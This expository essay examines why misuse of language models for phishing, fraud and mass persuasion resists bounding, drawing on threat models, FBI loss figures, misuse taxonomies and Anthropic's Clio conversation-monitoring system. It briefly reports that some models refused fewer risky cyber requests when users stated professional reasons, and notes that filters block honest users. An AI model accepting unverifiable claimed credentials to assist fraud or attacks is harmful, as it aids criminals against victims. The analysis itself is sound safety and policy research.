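# Why the misuse of language models is hard to bound: persuasion, fraud and mass-produced text

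## What misuse is, and what it would mean to bound it

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developer trains it to predict what is likely to come next in a very large body of writing, and then to follow instructions. A user types a request in ordinary language and gets back a letter, a summary, a translation or working computer code. Researchers call such models general-purpose AI because they can do many different tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or ranks search results. ChatGPT, the best-known product of this kind, had about 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

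Most people who ask a model for a letter have an honest use for it, but a few want to steal money or frighten someone, and the model's writing skill helps them too. Misuse, or abuse, is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse in nearly the same way, and they exclude accidents and incompetent use because nobody intends the harm in those cases. They concede that "harmful" is a value-laden word, which makes misuse a political concept in borderline cases, and they keep to cases that large parts of society would call harmful. Phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, is among the clearest cases.

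Harm can also come from a system that goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues call this malfunction, which includes invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. They use a separate category, systemic risk, for the effects of wide adoption, such as lost jobs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an accident in which one misplaced character produced a model that wrote fluent text and made it as offensive as possible. This was not misuse, because the engineers did not intend it. With a phishing email, the model may do exactly what its user asks and do it well, writing a courteous, correctly spelled note that appears to come from a bank. The harmful aim comes from the user, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. A developer who searches the note for faults will find none, because the harm lies in who sends it, to whom and why, which the text need not show. Malfunction and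 misuse can overlap, as when a model that should refuse a criminal's request fails to do so.

For most products, the intended purpose determines what counts as misuse. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, follows the European Union's AI Act in taking this approach. Its coding rules require one clause stating the system's purpose as the provider presents it. Any use inconsistent with that clause is misuse, even if the system worked as designed and someone used it to cause harm. The clause is easy to write for a face-recognition gate at an airport. But if a company offers a chatbot as a writing aid, a phishing email seems to fit the clause, since it is writing. Whether the email counts as misuse then depends on the company's usage policy (its rules on what people may do with the model) or on the user's intent, which the definition above relies on.

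Analysts anticipate misuse by writing a threat model, which describes who would misuse a system, for what end, by what steps and against whom. Suppose a small gang with poor English wants a building firm to pay a genuine invoice into the gang's account. The gang finds out who pays the firm's bills, writes to that clerk as the supplier, answers the clerk's questions, and moves the money on before anyone notices. A language model can write the messages and answer the questions, and perhaps look up the names. It helps much less with setting up the bank account and finding people to withdraw the cash. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines for makers of large general-purpose models, similarly notes that harms to public safety often result from a chain of tasks, and that a model helps with only some of them.

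### Three bounds, tried on phishing

A bound is a justified upper limit. Someone who asks whether misuse has a bound may want a complete list of its kinds, a limit on how often each kind occurs, or a limit on how much harm each does. People run these together, and then take evidence for one as evidence for another. A little notation keeps them apart. Let n₁ be the number of times the first kind of misuse occurs in a year and h₁ the average harm it does each time, and so on for the other kinds. The total harm H is then

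H = n₁h₁ + n₂h₂ + n₃h₃ + …

A complete list of the kinds of misuse determines how many terms the sum has. Limits on frequency cap each n, and limits on harm cap each h. If the list is incomplete, the sum is missing some terms, and we can't estimate their size from the terms we know.

Phishing is a well-known kind of misuse. Mail providers filter for it and employers train their staff to spot it. But knowing about this kind of misuse doesn't limit the number of messages. Anderljung and Hazell gave the price of 750 words from one of OpenAI's models in 2023 as a fifth of a cent. At that rate, a million messages of 150 words each cost $400 to write. Any remaining limit on the number must come from something other than the cost of writing, such as spam filters, blocked accounts or the supply of addresses.

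Even if those filters work and put a firm limit on the number of messages, the harm may still have no limit. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and in its figures the number of complaints and the size of the losses are only loosely related. The last column below divides losses by complaints.

| Type of complaint, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
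|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) | 191,561 | $216 million | about $1,100 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | about $118,500 |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | about $20,700 |

Phishing drew more complaints than any other crime. Business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a company's email account to divert a payment, drew about an eighth as many but cost fourteen times as much. The messages in the two crimes can look much alike. A filter that halved the number of deceptive emails would do little to reduce total losses if it missed the ones sent to employees who pay invoices.

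The reported losses are not an upper bound either. They include only what victims chose to report, and the FBI warns that its reported ransomware losses are artificially low because they normally leave out lost business and some victims give no figure. Losses can also appear under a different category from the crime that led to them. If someone gives a phisher a password in March, the resulting loss may be recorded as identity theft in June.

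A limit on harm can exist without the other two. A bank that lets no more than $1,000 a day leave an account caps the daily loss from that account, whatever trick a criminal uses and however often, and it doesn't need a list of tricks to do so. But the cap covers only money, and only one account at a time, so total losses can still grow with the number of victims.

We also learn little from averages about the worst case, which is the most harmful misuse that is realistically possible, whether or not it has happened. Bengio and colleagues mention company executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters. The largest loss on record proves that a loss of that size can happen, but a larger one may also be possible.

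### Likelihood, impact and what a model adds

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute uses the same two factors. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $10,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million both give an expected loss of $100, but hardly anyone would prepare for them in the same way. This is one reason to record probability and severity separately.

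An engineer assessing a car's brakes can estimate the likelihood and impact of a failure because brakes have a single function and a long record of failures. The Institute similarly asks model developers to write threat models, which it calls threat profiles, before training begins, and to estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat. The estimates should account for the number of malicious actors, their motives and abilities, the tools they already have, and the barriers they face. For a new model with no record, the Institute suggests using evidence from models already in use with similar abilities. But it concedes that people can apply a general-purpose model in fields its developer never considered, which makes misuse hard to anticipate and complicates measuring it.

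The likelihood of phishing depends on how many people want to phish, but the developer sees only requests, and a request for a polite payment reminder looks the same from an honest firm as from a criminal gang. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe AI-enabled crimes are, and they suspect that embarrassment keeps some victims from reporting. Impact is also hard to estimate because it depends so much on the recipient. The same email does nothing in a spam folder and may ruin a small firm if the right clerk opens it. Phishing is at least a familiar crime. If nobody has thought of a misuse, nobody can estimate its likelihood or impact, and leaving it out of the assessment has the same effect as entering zero. Anderljung and Hazell, who want developers to assess their models before release, say that one should not expect such assessments to be fully comprehensive.

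A full sheet would still not show what the model was responsible for, since criminals sent phishing emails long before language models could write them. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what the same people could do with existing tools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a schematic formula for the underlying idea:

effective capability = f(C_user, C_AI, X)

Here C_user is what the user can do unaided, C_AI is what the AI system can do, and X is the outside access they have between them. Nobody has quantified the function f, and assistance need not improve performance. For example, a practised fraudster may gain nothing from a clumsy model. The marginal risk is the harm the user could do with the effective capability minus the harm they could do with C_user and the older tools.

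Crime statistics seldom measure that difference. The FBI marked 22,364 of its 2025 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. Some of that money would have gone to the same thieves anyway. Victims also do not always know that AI was used, so the count may miss cases where it made the fraud possible. The difference also depends on the baseline. If "existing tools" includes last year's models, each release may be found to add only a little risk even while the total added over five years is large.

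### The claim in the GPT-3 paper

The idea that misuse of language models has no natural limit goes back to 2020, when OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, then its largest language model. Its section on misuse argued that powerful language models could assist any "socially harmful activity that relies on generating text". It gave six examples: misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and pretexting, which means inventing a false identity or story to get something out of someone. The paper reasoned that many of these activities are held back by the need for people who can write well enough, and that a model that writes well removes this constraint.

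The word "any" makes this a strong claim about the kinds of harmful activity a model can assist, but the claim doesn't cover how often misuse happens or how much harm it does. A bought essay counts as much as a national propaganda campaign, and a model that saves a spammer two minutes has assisted a harmful activity. OpenAI's researchers knew that a list of applications would not be enough, so they borrowed from security practice, where an analyst identifies threats, estimates their likelihood and impact, and combines the two. They looked at potential applications, the actors involved and those actors' incentives.

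To assess who might misuse the models, the researchers had monitored forums where people discuss misinformation, malware and fraud. They saw a good deal of talk about misuse after the first release of GPT-2, the predecessor that OpenAI made public in stages during 2019, then fewer experiments and no successful deployment. The talk rose and fell with press coverage. Well-resourced groups, such as those working for states, do not discuss their operations in public, so OpenAI asked professional threat analysts about them. The analysts had noticed no change in the operations that might have benefited from language models. They thought the models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that they were better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling their output were at an early stage.

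The paper observed that phishing is popular with all kinds of attackers because it is cheap, easy and pays well, and that language models would probably make it cheaper still. But unreliable output limited the models' usefulness to attackers. A disinformation bot that writes sensibly 99% of the time still needs a person to catch the remaining 1%, which limits the size of the operation. The researchers expected that models would eventually become consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious actors more.

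The reasons for calm have held up less well than the list of misuses. GPT-3 repeated and contradicted itself and became incoherent over long passages, but its short news articles were already convincing. Readers asked whether a person or the model had written them were right 52% of the time, close to guessing. By 2025, models were also being tested in conversation. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who exchanged messages for five minutes took OpenAI's later model GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time. The two figures come from different tasks and do not show a trend, but a conversation lets a suspicious reader ask questions, which an article does not. Models now also work as agents that can look things up, use tools and carry out a series of steps with little supervision, so the person who had to check every message has less to do. The actors have changed as well. Bengio and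 colleagues report strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their cyber operations, and that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to people who could not have built their own.

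## Why a text generator has no fixed list of harmful uses

The GPT-3 paper gave little space to the reasons for its claim about "any" harmful activity that relies on text. The argument behind the claim has four premises:

1. Writing is an input to most social activity, so a machine that writes has roughly as many uses as society has activities.
2. Each harmful use has many versions, because actors, aims, channels, targets and languages combine.
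3. Models gain abilities that nobody planned, so new uses appear after the developer has drawn up a list.
4. Harm often lies in what someone does with a text and not in the text itself, so nobody can complete the list by reading what the model writes.

No fixed list of harmful uses exists against which a developer could check requests. This conclusion depends more on the claim about context than on the claim about unplanned abilities, although the second claim is more exciting and has attracted most of the research and dispute.

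### The uses of a writer

People apply for jobs, sue their landlords, raise money and look for a spouse partly by writing, and each of these activities has a dishonest version. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) divides misuse into misinformation and manipulation, cybersecurity, surveillance and censorship, warfare and physical harm, and dangerous biology and chemistry. It also includes "domain-specific misuses", an open-ended category that could cover any domain. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes an "almost endless universe" of possible malicious uses.

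Offering a model for one purpose does not shorten the list of harmful uses much. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that with the right inputs they could discuss any topic, so the game gave them general access to GPT-3.

The premise is true, but an activity can use writing without being limited by it. A bank robber may hand the cashier a written note, yet bank robbery isn't held back by a shortage of good notes. The gang that diverts a building firm's payment still needs a bank account, however good its letters are.

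### Counting the combinations

Suppose an analyst distinguishes 5 kinds of actor (a lone fraudster, a gang, a state agency, a stalker, an unscrupulous firm), 8 aims, 6 channels, 10 groups of targets and 20 languages. The number of combinations is

5 × 8 × 6 × 10 × 20 = 48,000

and one more channel would add 8,000. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones give a total too large to test case by case.

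The total greatly overstates the number of distinct threats. A fake bank letter in Danish and the same letter in Swedish are one fraud, and a bank that delays large payments to new accounts stops both. Adding languages mainly helps a fraud reach more people. Dropping the languages leaves 2,400 combinations, and merging the channels leaves 400. Many of those are implausible, since a state agency has little reason to charge pensioners fake parcel fees. If a quarter are plausible, 100 threats remain, and a small team could write a page on each.

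Several combinations can also occur in one operation. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, from August 2026, describes a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. These count as at least three threats when the combinations are multiplied out, but OpenAI could act against all of them by banning one group's accounts.

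The count can also be too low, because each factor includes only what the analyst thought of. If there is a ninth aim, the count misses 6,000 combinations and perhaps a dozen distinct threats. Multiplying the factors therefore produces a long but fixed list. The list is open-ended only if something keeps adding entries that the analyst did not have.

### Abilities that nobody planned

New abilities in the models are one possible source of such entries. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, contrasted them with a quantity that developers can predict very well. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each word, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. When developers increase computing power, training data and the number of parameters (the adjustable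 numbers inside a model) in the right proportions, loss falls along a power law:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and a and b are constants that developers estimate from smaller models. The relationship is a straight line on logarithmic scales, so a developer can train a few small models, extend the line, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

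A language model's ability at a single task can jump as the model gets larger. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. On a test of language understanding where guessing would score 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% at sizes below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compared single abilities to weather, which is harder to predict than the seasonal average. One task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes slowly.

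Researchers also tested language models on tasks that nobody had built them for. In one experiment, the models read a person's age, gender, occupation and past film ratings, then predicted that person's rating of another film, from 1 to 5. Random guessing gives a typical error of 1.91, and predicting each film's average rating gives 0.98. The smallest model's error was 1.06 and the largest model's was 0.94, against 0.82 for the best specialised system. The error fell smoothly enough with model size to extrapolate that a language model would need about 800 trillion parameters to match that system.

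Another experiment used records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The researchers gave language models short descriptions of defendants, with 50 solved examples, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They stressed that language models should not do this job, and chose it for that reason. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program. When the description included race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting a new crime was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. In a further test, rude or disrespectful output increased smoothly with model size.

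These experiments are weak evidence for sudden jumps in ability, since accuracy on the crime task also rose with model size. They are better evidence that an ability can go unnoticed until someone asks for it. An unnoticed ability affects a list of misuses in much the same way as a sudden jump, because a developer who never thinks of scoring defendants will not list it.

Later researchers argued over whether the jumps were real. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps might be a mirage produced by the choice of score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the dispute. Steady progress on individual digits could look like a sudden ability to add if only fully correct answers count. If a model gets each digit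 of a three-digit answer right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. As p rises from 20% to 43% to 93%, the share of correct answers goes from 0.8% to 8% to 80%, which is close to GPT-3's recorded results.

Even with this explanation, the jump can still do harm. Someone who needs a sum needs every digit, and a fraudster whose story fails at one point may lose the victim. A smooth measure gives a warning only if someone tracked it in advance. The choice of score also doesn't explain every case. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a threshold, even on continuous scores. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied several small models, following ten versions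 of each that differed only in their random starting values. Some of the smallest versions never learned to continue a repeated string. All the larger ones did, but at different points in training. The probability of the right answer, which is a continuous score, stayed near zero and then jumped. Their largest model was less than a four-hundredth the size of GPT-3, though, so the result may not carry over to commercial models.

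A language model's average performance across tasks is easier to predict than its performance on a single task. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reported predicting a model's overall task performance to within 0.05%, using a twentieth of the computing power. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined that study's 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped. They acknowledge that better methods may overcome the difficulty. Someone worried about a particular misuse needs a forecast for a single task, and those forecasts have been less reliable.

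Loss has become a poorer guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), also an author of the 2022 paper, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. They plot loss against release date, not computing power, so this does not refute the power law, but predictions that extended the old trend by date would have been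 badly wrong.

Language models can have abilities that their developers didn't plan, so no list of their harmful uses is final. But these unplanned abilities matter less for fraud and persuasion than for some other misuses, because writing a convincing letter takes only abilities that models are well known to have.

### A payment reminder, honest and fraudulent

A plumber might write to a customer who owes money, "Invoice 4471 for $2,300 is now two weeks overdue. Please pay by Friday to the account below." This is ordinary business, but it is fraud if an impostor sends the same customer the same words with a different account number.

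A fraudulent payment reminder can have the same wording as an honest one. A filter that works from the text alone can't determine whether the debt exists, who is sending the message, or who owns the account, so it must treat the two alike. If it blocks 30% of the fraudulent reminders, it also blocks 30% of the honest ones. A more sophisticated filter would have the same problem. At best, it could estimate how often people who request such a text are lying, but the text doesn't contain that rate either.

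*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) separates three kinds of context that affect harm: the surrounding text, the application, and the society in which people use it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, pairs the same request with an innocent and a malicious motive. For example, a person collecting memes may be studying online culture or looking for offensive ones to upset people with. The study's labelling rules include an "ambiguous" category for requests that a reasonable reader could take either way.

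A request sometimes reveals the user's intent, as when someone asks for help robbing a named person, and a filter can catch that. But someone can also divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Asking users for their reasons helps only if they answer truthfully. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested how stated reasons affect models by adding statements to cybersecurity requests, such as that the user worked in a security team. Three of the five models barely changed their responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests without the statements and between 20.8% and 50.6% with them, depending on the statement. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but the share of legitimate requests it helped with fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%.

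### What it costs to prevent misuse

Anderljung and Hazell call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff: nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. They propose estimating it by multiplying two ratios:

value ratio = (misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses it catches ÷ share of uses it catches) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

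"It" is the filter or other restriction, and "uses" means legitimate ones. If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys. (One sentence in their paper defines targetedness the other way up, but the equation fits their argument.)

Invented numbers for the payment reminder illustrate the calculation. One request in 1,000 is fraudulent, a fraud costs its victim $5,000 on average, and an honest reminder is worth $10 to its sender. The value ratio is about 0.001 × 500, or 0.5. A filter that works from the text catches equal shares of both, so if its effect on each is also equal, the targetedness ratio is 1. The product is 0.5, which means honest users lose two dollars for every dollar of fraud prevented. The true figure would be lower, because an impostor who is refused can copy last month's invoice. But if one request in 100 were fraudulent, the product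 would be about 5, and blocking would prevent more loss than it caused. Whether blocking is worthwhile therefore depends on the fraud rate, which the developer doesn't know.

Toxin design is easier to restrict than text generation. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who in 2021 made a drug-discovery program search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and obtained a list of more than 40,000. Toxicity can be predicted from the molecule itself, so a filter can block molecules above a threshold. Few people have a good reason to want them, and those who do, such as researchers working on countermeasures, could apply for approval. The possible harm is also enormous. Both facts favour a restriction, though it wouldn't stop someone who trained their own model.

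Persuasive writing does badly on both. A marketing email tries to get a stranger to click a link and spend money, and so does a phishing email. Anderljung and Hazell expect that preventing a model from writing personalised phishing messages would be technically difficult and could noticeably interfere with legitimate use. Political text may be even harder. A campaign leaflet and a post from an influence operation (an organised, covert attempt to change what a public believes or does) can contain the same sentences. They may differ only in that the post's author is pretending to be a local voter. Honest persuasion is also very common, and a single misleading post usually does little harm, which lowers the value ratio. Anderljung and Hazell suggest looking at a user's behaviour across many outputs instead of judging each one. This would improve the targeting, but they note that interventions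 can raise privacy concerns.

### Whether an open list means large harm

One objection is that pens and telephones have no complete list of misuses either, and people live with both. Even an endless list of misuses can add up to a small amount of harm. If each newly discovered kind of misuse did half the harm of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the harm of the first.

The four premises logically support the conclusion that checking every listed misuse does not amount to checking every possible misuse. They don't show that the unlisted ones are frequent or severe, or that a limit at a bottleneck, such as a bank's cap on transfers, would fail against them. But misuses discovered later aren't necessarily less harmful. In the FBI's figures, business email compromise caused far greater losses than phishing with far fewer complaints, so a rare kind of misuse can still be among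 the most costly.

Whether the unlisted misuses are small is therefore an empirical question. Goldstein and Sastry divide it into stages: whether a system can serve a given malicious use at all, how well it does so compared with other methods, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. Most of the 48,000 combinations above would presumably pass the first stage and fail the others, which supports the objection. However, assessors can apply these stages only to uses someone has thought of, and their observation of actual use is incomplete because malicious actors try to hide what they do.

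## How risk assessments list the misuses

A risk assessment starts with an ordered list of kinds of misuse or harm, which researchers call a taxonomy. They use it to decide what to test and what to watch for. Some build it by reasoning about what people might do with a model, while others collect cases of what people have done. Both methods are useful, but most taxonomies don't show how often each kind of misuse happens.

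### Lists from expert judgement

In 2021, when there was little misuse of language models to observe, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind sorted the models' risks into six areas, one of which was malicious use. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) still used six similar areas when they surveyed safety tests in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*. They define malicious use as AI systems reducing costs for people trying to cause harm, or making their activities easier, and give fraud and weapons as examples.

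Experts can list a harm in a risk assessment before anyone has suffered it, which matters a great deal for weapons. But a misuse that is only conceivable can then look as well established as one that happens every day.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has supplemented its general framework for managing AI risks with a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. The profile is a voluntary guide to reducing risks throughout a system's life. Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Harms* that organisations increasingly refer to it in their purchasing and internal rules, which gives its headings some practical force. A buyer who copies the headings into a contract decides which harms the supplier must answer for, and can easily leave out a harm that has no heading.

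In the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They divide malicious use into fake content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. They acknowledge that their categories are not exhaustive and can overlap, and that listing a risk does not mean it is likely or severe. They narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI abilities. It has no separate sections on spam or fraudulent essays, which are both on the GPT-3 paper's list.

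### Lists from reported cases

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, searched social media, blogs and news sites for reports of generative AI misuse between January 2023 and March 2024, removed duplicates, and kept 191 cases. They started with categories from earlier research and revised them as two of the researchers independently read each report.

The result is a taxonomy of tactics. Ten of them exploit what a model can do, for example by impersonating a real person. The others attack the model itself, for example by jailbreaking it, which means getting around its safety restrictions. Nearly nine in ten cases exploited ordinary abilities, and most needed very little technical skill. Impersonation was the most common tactic. Mass production of content, invented online personas and falsified evidence were also frequent. Marchal and colleagues also recorded what each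 actor seemed to want:

| Apparent goal | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing public opinion | 27% | Faked recordings of politicians |
| Making money from products or services | 21% | Mass-produced articles that earn advertising revenue |
| Scams and fraud | 18% | Advertisements in which a faked celebrity recommends an investment |
| Research and testing | 15% | Demonstrations of a model's weaknesses |
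| Harassment | 6% | Fake intimate images of women and girls |

The paper presents these as shares of cases, but the percentages in its table are shares of 249 uses of tactics. A case that combined two tactics therefore counts twice as much as a case that used one.

Marchal and colleagues define misuse as any deliberate use that may lead to harm, even if the user does not intend harm. Their sample therefore includes researchers probing for weaknesses and activists who recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to lobby the US Congress. They point out that many such uses break no company's rules. A list compiled from usage policies would have missed them.

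The sample is also limited as evidence about language models, because only 78 of the 258 links Marchal and colleagues drew between tactics and media involved text. For impersonation, only 3 of 56 did, since most impersonators faked a voice or a video. The study is good evidence that crude misuse was common among cases that reached the press, but much weaker evidence about persuasive letters.

### Grouping real conversations

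Journalists usually hear about a misuse after somebody has noticed it. A company that runs a chatbot has the requests themselves, but users send millions of messages a day, far more than its staff could read, and many are private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to analyse conversations with its chatbot, Claude. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for instance by topic, and leaves out private details.
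2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into groups. It starts with k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. A language model gives each group a title and a description, then arranges the groups under broader headings for analysts to browse.

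Clio sorts conversations into categories without anyone having to say in advance what to look for. In a trial on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

In one group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's usage policy, but the pattern across accounts revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned it. Anthropic also found coordinated accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude.

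Clio helped Anthropic check its other filters. These filters had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Clio is meant to find risks that nobody anticipated, but the published cases are mostly hidden examples of familiar misuses, such as spam. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't detect a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It also can't prove that a misuse is absent, or establish what happens after a conversation ends or what a user intends. It would probably group an impostor's payment reminder with a plumber's genuine one. The method therefore works best on frequent, repetitive misuse, which a careful criminal has every reason to avoid.

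### The large compilations

Some researchers have begun merging the many existing lists. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extracts 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks and classifies each by cause and subject. The project's website, MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gives seven subject domains with 24 subdomains. Intentional misuse has its own domain with three subdomains: disinformation, surveillance and influence; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; and cyberattacks and weapons.

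MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories that December, or about 22 per framework, close to the overall average of 23. But an entry isn't necessarily a new kind of risk. Slattery and colleagues note that different words often describe identical concerns, and most of the 1,725 entries fit into the 24 subdomains. The total therefore reflects how much people have written about AI risk more than the number of distinct risks.

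The overlap between frameworks is far from complete. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported on the first version that even the most thorough framework omitted about 30% of the risks found across them all. That figure counts only risks that at least one other framework lists. Estimating how many kinds of risk all the frameworks miss requires a statistical method, which a longer list doesn't provide.

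*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) identifies 314 types of risk, drawn from eight regulatory frameworks in the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 policies at nine companies. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a set of safety tests based on that taxonomy, describes four broad categories that divide into 16, then 45, then the 314. The taxonomy has practical weight because each entry reflects an existing rule, but a misuse can enter it only after a government or company has written about it.

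### One scam call centre, three taxonomies

Suppose a call centre poses as a bank's fraud department. A chatbot drafts the callers' scripts, suggests replies while the victim is talking, and handles the text-message conversations by itself. One victim moves $9,000 into a "safe account" that the gang controls. An analyst might classify this event under three taxonomies as follows.

| Taxonomy | Where the event goes | What remains unclear |
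|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; intentional; after deployment | Whether a human or the AI system caused it |
| Marchal and colleagues | Scam and fraud, by up to four tactics | Which tactics apply |
| Bengio and colleagues | Fake content and crime, or influence and manipulation | Which of the two |

The MIT repository's classification by cause sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system made the decision or took the action. A person reading from a script is clearly a human cause. When a chatbot persuades a victim by text message to transfer money, an analyst could choose either. The fraud subdomain is also very broad, putting a student's plagiarized essay under the same heading as the theft of a pensioner's savings.

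Marchal and colleagues use "impersonation" only for posing as real people. If the gang invents a bank employee, the tactic is "sockpuppeting", their term for creating a false persona. Copying the bank's branding is "counterfeit", sending thousands of messages is "scaling and amplification", and adapting them to each victim is "targeting and personalisation". An event filed under all four tactics would count four times as much in the table of goals as an event filed under one.

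Bengio and colleagues discuss scams in their section on fake content and crime, which they say covers harms other than manipulation. But their section on manipulation includes criminals who manipulate people into sending money, and nearly every scam seems to do this.

All three taxonomies classify the event as fraud, but their disagreements cause problems when someone wants to count incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents involving AI, has used the number 4.3 for fraud and scams. On the MIT repository's current page, fraud is 4.2, and 4.3 is cyberattacks and weapons. An analyst who matched the two by number would record the call centre case under cyberattacks and weapons.

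None of these classifications includes how many people the gang robbed or how much it took from each. They also leave out how much risk the chatbot adds compared with a printed script.

### Kinds without frequencies

A taxonomy lists the kinds of misuse but not how often each occurs or how much harm each case does, and an estimate of total harm needs both. Bengio and colleagues say that most evidence on harm from AI-generated fake content comes from incident databases, and that there are few systematic measurements or studies of whole populations. Monthly reports of such incidents in a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, have risen significantly since 2021, though some of that rise may come from greater attention to AI.

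Surveys can improve the measurement of misuse because they can reach victims who never complained to anyone. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. Researchers could ask about fraud in the same way.

Press reports are a poor guide to the scale of misuse. The AI Incident Database listed 193 incidents under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, whereas the FBI marked 22,364 complaints as AI-related in 2025 alone. One incident can have thousands of victims, so the number of complaints can't be worked out from the number of incidents. The mix of reported cases is probably skewed as well. Marchal and colleagues warn that the media favour sensational incidents and that covert misuse may go unreported. Among the 45 uses of tactics that they linked to fraud, 22 were impersonation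 and only 2 were personalised targeting, whereas phishing was the most common category in the FBI's figures. The comparison is loose because the FBI's phishing figures include messages written without AI, but news outlets are more likely to report a faked celebrity than a phishing email.

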